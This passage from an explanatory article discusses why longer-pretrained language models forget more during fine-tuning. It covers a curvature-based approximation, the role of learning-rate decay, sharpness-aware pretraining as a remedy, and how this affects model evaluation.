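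The longer-trained models were more fragile. When Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, those with more pretraining lost more. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, express the idea as

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the weights and $\kappa$ is the curvature, or how sharply the pretraining loss bends upwards in that direction. A change twice as large causes four times the forgetting, and a model in a sharply curved region forgets more from the same change.

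Rofin and colleagues attribute the fragility largely to how developers lower the learning rate late in pretraining. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, sensitivity to noise stayed level until the learning rate began to fall, then rose abruptly, as did forgetting. They concede that this evidence is correlational. The falling rate also can't be the whole explanation, because when Springer and colleagues pretrained small models whose learning rates all fell to zero, those trained on more tokens were still more fragile.

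Developers can reduce forgetting before fine-tuning begins. Watts and colleagues pretrained models so that small disturbances to the weights would do little harm. A model with 60 million parameters pretrained this way forgot 80% less after training on code, at the same loss on the code. When they used the method only for the last stage of training OLMo-2-1B, the model forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics.

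Overtraining complicates the case for fine-tuning models before measuring them. The OLMo-1B version with more pretraining did better on the benchmarks as a base model but worse after fine-tuning. An evaluator who fine-tuned both versions first would have ranked it second, even though it had learned more from pretraining, because the ranking would have reflected how well they kept their abilities through fine-tuning.
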